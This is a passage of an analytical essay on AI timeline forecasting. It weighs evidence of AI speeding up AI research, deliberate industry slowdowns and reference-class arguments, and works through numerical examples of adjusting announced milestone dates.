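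The size of the surprise depends on where the true figure falls in METR's range. At the low end, 1.3 times the old pace, AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.24 times. That would have confirmed an existing forecast, since the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had, according to Mowshowitz, expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. At the high end, even the new dates might be too late.

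Lifland's reversal was the largest. In August he said he was glad he had pushed his original forecast later than the group's 2025 model suggested. Three months later, he expected a more demanding milestone to arrive about three years earlier than his old date for a superhuman coder.

### Google DeepMind's contrary report

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal index of capability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

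People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Amodei's deadline is a poor milestone even if he met it, because a company can have AI write most of its code and still wait for people to decide what to build, check the result and run the experiments.

Both reports could be right about their own companies. Anthropic may use AI more effectively in research, or the speed-up may have reached Google later. METR's lower figure of 1.4, which included other developers, would be consistent with Anthropic having accelerated more than its rivals. But Google DeepMind assessed itself, while METR is an outside group that took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. I would give METR's report more weight as evidence that a speed-up is possible, but I would not give either report much weight as evidence of how typical it is.

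Google DeepMind's position may already have changed. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said that AI systems' help in building their successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

### Deliberate delay

AI companies can also delay their work on purpose. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the industry needed to slow down enough to develop AI safely. He announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. No incident had prompted the decision. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six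 Weeks* (2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that in his group's model the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, an estimate he thought was slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the pause, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

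Restricting how companies use new models would have a larger effect, because it would interrupt the process by which AI speeds up AI research:

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

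These are medians from wide distributions, based on the assumption that the waits apply throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. Amodei proposed the longer wait as a rule for the whole industry.

The estimates also limit how much of a missed forecast deliberate delay can excuse. If 2027 passed without a superhuman AI researcher, Anthropic's six-week delay would account for only a few days of the error, according to the group's model.

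## Whether and how to apply delay records to AI timelines

A forecast that AI will reach some milestone in two years is probably too early if judged by the track record of company launch dates, but probably too late if judged by that of expert panels predicting benchmark scores. People who know both records still disagree about which one to apply, partly because they are predicting different things.

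### The case for moving dates back

In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Rodney Brooks (2019) argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with all the abilities of a person, can't arrive before a machine that can drive, because AGI would be able to drive. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, had recently said that driverless cars would join the roads slowly over 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that AGI would take at least that long, and probably much longer, because he considers driving a very low bar. In a survey of 18 people, the average date for AGI was 2099. Brooks had answered 2200, and later wished he had said 2300.

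The argument holds for an AI that can do everything a person can, but 30 to 50 years is the wrong number to use, because Urmson was estimating how long driverless cars would take to spread. A reader pointed out that Urmson had also predicted small services within five years, and Waymo opened one in Phoenix 17 months after Brooks's post. Brooks answered that such cars would work only in limited areas, which is still true. But even a car that could drive anywhere would take decades to replace the cars people already own. The argument also doesn't apply to the many AI timelines that concern milestones involving no driving, such as the automated coder.

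Brooks (August 2026) makes a broader case in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that software typically takes another 20 or more to reach mass use. He thinks a technology needs over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. When a reader suggested that these periods were getting shorter, he replied that people had made the same mistake about all his earlier examples.

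Brooks (2026) is less definite in his November essay, *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*. He credits machine learning with "tremendous success after success" and compares it to steam power, which transformed the world repeatedly but was no use for aeroplanes. He thinks current methods may reach a similar limit, and that nobody knows when. This uncertainty is a good reason for wide error bars but a weaker reason for a later median, since steam power's run of successes lasted about 200 years.

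Karpathy's argument is about the gap between a demonstration and a product. In October 2025 he said AGI was at least a decade away and called the work of current AI agents "slop" (Fortune, 2025). When Patel asked what would take ten years, he answered, "Actually making it work" (quoted in FutureSearch, *AI 2027 Six Months Later*, 2025).

Within two months, Karpathy had changed his mind about coding agents. In November he was still writing about 80 percent of his code by hand, but by December agents were doing 80 percent of the work, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). In February 2026 he wrote that such agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is compatible with his ten-year estimate for AGI, since he still directs the agents, but they began to work for supervised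 programming far sooner than he had expected.

In 2018, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee was excited by Waymo's agreement to buy up to 62,000 minivans and wrongly thought self-driving cars were about to become a large business. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, Lee (2025) wrote that the mood in the AI industry felt a lot like that earlier period. His experience is a useful warning against relying on an industry's mood, but the two businesses have since developed very differently. Two years after the minivan deal, Waymo still had no driverless service open to the general public, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $100 billion eighteen months after Lee's article.

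Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that a long chain of causes separates better AI from its effects on society, and that benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system, not when its makers develop it. Many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so an AI system can't remove them by improving its own design.

George Hotz, whose company, comma, sells hardware, gives physical examples of such limits in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026, written as geohot). He points out that a chip takes three months to make and a cheap shipment from China spends three weeks on a boat, however intelligent the customer is.

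### The case for a small adjustment

Christiano lost his bets on self-driving cars but became only somewhat more sceptical about AI. In 2023 he gave a roughly 30 percent chance of transformative AI by July 2033, meaning AI with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. He said that seeing things take surprisingly long had moved his forecast later, but not enough to lower that chance below 30 percent.

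One miss should not change a forecaster's mind much. Suppose Christiano had thought the true chance of the event was equally likely to be 60 percent, as he forecast, or 30 percent. The event fails to happen 40 percent of the time in the first case and 70 percent in the second. After losing, he should raise the probability that he had been too optimistic from 50 percent to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.4), or about 64 percent.

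He also saw a difference in what insiders believed. The people he knew in self-driving thought a 30 percent chance by 2023 was too high, while the AGI researchers he most respected thought a 30 percent chance by 2033 was too low. And he had spent 10 to 20 hours studying self-driving and thousands studying AI.

Neither point is very strong. Insiders at car companies announced dates that were much too early, and Christiano chose which AI researchers to respect. A reader also objected that extra hours don't help someone whose model is wrong. Christiano's best evidence is probably his own record on AI, where he thought his predictions had missed about as often in each direction. But he gave these numbers in 2023, before most of the progress that the expert panels underestimated.

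### The case against moving dates back

Todd argued in March 2025 that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), more computing time per answer, and better software for running models as agents. All four have kept working so far. Although many people accused him of believing company hype, he now thinks that about three of his rough projections for the end of 2026 are on track and three or four were too conservative. Adding a delay would have made most of these projections less accurate.

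*AI 2027* also extrapolates measured trends, and its record is more mixed. Slightly later dates would have made the scenario more accurate, but its authors later had to reverse the delay they added to their own forecasts during 2025.

Other people changed their minds at the wrong time too. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says he set out early in the year to explain why people's AGI timelines were getting longer, but opinion reversed just as he was finishing. He thinks the result may be the worst-timed thing he has ever published.

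### Which stage the forecast is about

Some of this disagreement disappears once we separate capability from its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor think technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects, so they could accept all of Todd's scores without changing their thesis. Their example is a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo, later an author of *AI 2027*, predicted what the world would look like in 2026. They call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say he was mostly wrong about the direction of the social effects, as he later agreed.

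The two sides disagree more seriously about AI that its own developer uses. In *AI 2027*, the most important early user of AI systems that do AI research is the company that built them. That company doesn't have to persuade hospitals or rewrite anyone's contracts, so slow adoption elsewhere in the economy would not delay it much. Delays in selling to hospitals are therefore good evidence about when AI will change medicine, but poor evidence about when it will change AI research.

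### A product or a trend

Many important AI milestones fall between a trend in benchmark scores and a product such as a robotaxi service, because they require a trend to reach a level that nobody knows in advance. For example, the *AI 2027* forecasters have disagreed about how long a task an automated coder would need to handle.

If a trend is exponential, a mistake about the required level costs less time than one might expect:

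extra months = doubling time × log₂(true requirement / assumed requirement)

If the time horizon doubles every four months, raising the required horizon from one year to three delays the forecast date by about six months, and raising it to a hundred years delays it by only about 27 months. The forecast is much more sensitive to the trend. If the doubling time rises to eight months, the whole remaining wait doubles.

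This calculation doesn't help if the milestone also needs an ability that the trend doesn't measure. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), a summary of Wiblin's podcast episode, reports that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. Researchers have tried to measure this with simulated vending machines and a real café whose AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. The delay will be short if performance on messy work is improving at the same rate from a lower level, but it could be long if that performance depends on something current training doesn't provide.

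### Whether other work needs a driver's reliability

Christiano thinks people who expect reliability to hold back AI everywhere are overgeneralizing from driving. Driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, even for humans, because most minutes are easy and the main task is to avoid mistakes in the rare hard ones. In most jobs, he argues, the exceptional moments are more often opportunities.

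Mathematics is close to the opposite extreme. Suppose an AI system finds a correct proof in only 1 percent of its attempts, and a computer can check each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 percent. A car that succeeded on only 80 percent of its trips would be worthless, but one of METR's standard measures of coding ability uses that success rate. This difference may be one reason forecasters who expected slow progress did so badly on mathematics and programming.

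Long tasks done without supervision are more like driving. If a job has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it completes the whole job correctly only 37 percent of the time. If it notices and repairs 90 percent of its mistakes, that rises to about 90 percent. Some mistakes can't be repaired, such as paying the wrong person or deleting the only copy of a file. Companies will probably be slower to hand over work where an agent could make such mistakes.

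Christiano still expects the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" to be much bigger throughout machine learning than benchmark scores suggest.

Companies can also have people do what the technology can't. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, writes that besides remote advisers, Waymo's cars have support from agents whom passengers can call and gig workers who do things like closing a door left open. He has now agreed to count services with this kind of human support towards his prediction about 50 cities. An office could similarly start using AI well before it could replace everyone, with a few employees handling what it can't do.

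### Who made the forecast, and why

A company's record on launch dates applies best to its next launch date. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compares two of Musk's forecasts. In 2024, Musk predicted an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. In August 2026, he predicted that AI would be superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027. The second forecast is narrower because it leaves out physical work, but both were for the end of the following year. Marcus says he offered to bet a million dollars each time and got no reply.

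Musk's record of missed dates is a good reason to discount his new one, but it is little reason to discount a panel of experts who predict the same milestone. The experts have no product to sell, and recently their dates have been too late. Public sceptics, like Musk, have a stake in their forecasts, since a late date can protect their reputations.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Unlike a half-finished payroll system, AI systems help their developers do the remaining work. This is the best reason to think that AI differs from the projects in the delay records. METR's November report implies that AI makes work at Anthropic roughly 1.7 times as fast. If AI sped up the whole of a job by that much, a job that would take 42 months at the old pace would take about 25.

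Hotz's examples show why this may not continue. Suppose a research project takes ten months, with six spent on thinking and programming and four spent waiting for chips and training runs. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the project still takes 4.6 months, so it is only about 2.2 times as fast overall. Even if thinking and programming took no time, the project would take four months. METR measured overall improvement, so its figure already accounts for the time Anthropic spent waiting. But as AI gets faster, waiting will take up a growing share of the time unless researchers find ways to reduce it.

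Brooks would presumably call this another case of believing that this time is different. METR did measure a difference, but only at one company over about a year. That result makes the old delay records less relevant to AI research, but it is too limited to show how much faster the research will get.

### The reference class problem

Choosing a reference class can be hard even for ordinary forecasts. In *Multitudinous outside views*, a superforecaster tried in 2020 to find a base rate for Tesla's share price six months ahead. The shares cost $1,800 but had traded between $200 and $1,000 for 90 percent of the previous year, so their own history was a poor guide, and other car companies were a worse one. In general, we need some idea of what drives an outcome before we can say which past cases resemble it.

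AI is a much harder case. In a 2005 mailing-list exchange titled *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about whether past cases could be used to forecast it. Yudkowsky held that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI to allow an outside view, and that people tend to pick analogies after deciding on the answer. Hanson replied that even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement. He proposed collecting cases in which someone had predicted an event supposedly unlike any other, and counting how many came true and when. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson didn't use predictions by people whose names end in N instead, and objected that Hanson's class was biased from the start.

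Five years later, in Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he described three classes that people had used, or could use, for AI that improves itself:

| Reference class | Who proposed it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs that a new world is coming | a commenter called taw | it won't happen |
| Sudden increases in the rate of growth, such as farming and industry | Hanson | a new era in which the economy doubles every week or two |
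| Changes in how design happens, such as the origin of life | Yudkowsky | far more change than past trends suggest |

Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis". He preferred to reason about causes and accept vague predictions. Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the discussion, and that how well grounded each person's categories are is what matters.

Refusing to use reference classes has its own risk. In *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, one character suggests that the outside view may not work well when there are many possible classes. The other replies that if people can argue about classes, every software manager will claim their project belongs with those that finished on time. Both points seem right, since a manager with hundreds of similar projects to learn from has little excuse for ignoring them, but AGI forecasters have no past AGIs to learn from.

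Kokotajlo's *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) recommends dropping the term "outside view" because people use it for several methods of very different quality. Only one is a real reference class, with many closely similar cases. Others include loose analogy, extending a trend, and correcting for bias by intuition. One reviewer replied that the distinction between inside and outside views is still useful and that a ban goes too far. But Kokotajlo's vocabulary helps here, because the 1,471 IT projects are a reference class for another IT project but only an analogy for AGI, however many of them there are.

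Kahneman advised forecasters to use more than one reference class. According to Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), the forecast is probably about right if the classes agree, but the forecaster needs to think harder if they disagree. Different reference classes give different forecasts for AI timelines, so the second case applies here.

### A worked adjustment

Suppose an AI company promises that in 24 months it will demonstrate a system that can do a certain kind of office work. We can adjust this date using three records. The numbers below are illustrative, and they describe when the demonstration happens, not when offices start using the system.

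First, take Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders. Treat its lateness ratios of 1 to 3 as an 80 percent range, with a 10 percent chance of a ratio below 1 and a 10 percent chance of one above 3. If the ratios follow a lognormal distribution, the median is the square root of the two ends multiplied together:

median ratio = √(1 × 3) = 1.73

median wait = 24 × 1.73 = about 42 months

The company has only a 10 percent chance of meeting its date, and a 10 percent chance of taking more than 72 months.

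For software projects, an 80 percent range of 0.85 to 2 gives a median ratio of 1.3, which is in line with the audits. For panels that were too slow, a range of 0.2 to 1.25 gives a median of 0.5. To combine the three records, we average their probabilities for each date:

P(done by month t) = w₁ × P₁(t) + w₂ × P₂(t) + w₃ × P₃(t)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1 and reflect how relevant we think each record is. With equal weights, the chance of finishing by month 24 is the average of 10, 21 and 83 percent, or 38 percent.

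| Weights (company leaders / software / panels) | Median wait | Chance of meeting the 24-month date | 90% chance of finishing by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders only | 42 months | 10% | month 72 |
| Software only | 31 months | 21% | month 48 |
| Panels only | 12 months | 83% | month 30 |
| Equal | 29 months | 38% | month 56 |
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 34 months | 27% | month 64 |
| 20 / 20 / 60 | 21 months | 56% | month 49 |

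The forecast depends heavily on the weights. The fifth and sixth rows use the same three records, but the median moves from ten months late to three months early, and the chance of meeting the date doubles. More data on IT projects would make the second row more precise but wouldn't help us decide how much weight to give it. In the comments on *Multitudinous outside views*, its author argued that weights are better than nothing, but that a forecaster does better with a model of what causes the outcome.

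In this example, the panel record should get little weight. The panelists were outsiders who underestimated the technology, while a company has seen its own unreleased models and has a motive to name an early date. Dropping the panels and weighting the other two records equally gives a median of 35 months and a 16 percent chance of meeting the date. If a panel had made the 24-month forecast, the panel record should get most of the weight.

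In the table, we also assume that the company eventually succeeds. If we add a 10 percent chance that it never does, the equal-weight median rises from 29 to 31 months, and the chance of meeting the date falls from 38 to 34 percent.

### Correcting twice

An adjustment like this can go wrong if the forecaster has already made it. Suppose the company's engineers expected to need 14 months, and its managers, who knew that such work runs late, announced 24. Someone who then multiplies by 1.73 gets 42 months, three times the engineers' estimate. In an example from Kokotajlo's essay, a forecaster doubles a timeline because things generally take longer than people expect, and admits that he should look for data. If his readers double it again for the same reason, they are counting the same evidence twice.

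The same thing can happen in the other direction. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected the mistakes that made his forecasts too slow, so moving his newer forecasts earlier to correct for those mistakes may overshoot. A company's date may already assume that AI will speed up its research.

How to adjust a published date therefore depends on what the date already includes. If the date is a mode, as in *AI 2027*, converting it to a median will usually make it later, but that conversion doesn't correct for delays.

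### When early arrival costs more

The forecast with a median of 42 months also gives a 10 percent chance that the system arrives within 24 months. If the system is dangerous, people may need to prepare for the earlier date rather than the median.

Suppose a government wants safeguards ready before the system arrives. Let a be the cost of each month that the safeguards are ready but not yet needed, and b the cost of each month that the system exists without them. The total expected cost is lowest if the government picks the date for which

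P(the system arrives before the safeguards) = a / (a + b)

If a month of being unprepared is nine times as bad, that probability should be 10 percent. Based only on the record of company leaders, the deadline for the safeguards is then month 24, when the company promised the system. With equal weights, it is about month 8. Even these dates are too late if a single month without safeguards could cause permanent harm, because the formula assumes that damage builds up steadily.

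Brooks argued in 2019 that AGI was so far away that nobody could yet say anything sensible about the threats it might pose. That conclusion would follow if we were nearly certain of a long wait, but not if we only thought a forecast was more likely than not to run late.

For other decisions, AI arriving late does more harm than AI arriving early. A hospital that stops training radiologists because it expects AI to replace them will be short of staff if the AI is late. If each month of shortage costs nine times as much as each month of employing radiologists it no longer needs, the hospital should plan for the date by which the AI has a 90 percent chance of being ready. Based only on the record of company leaders, that date is month 72. The hospital would also have to allow for the time between a demonstration and a system it could safely use.
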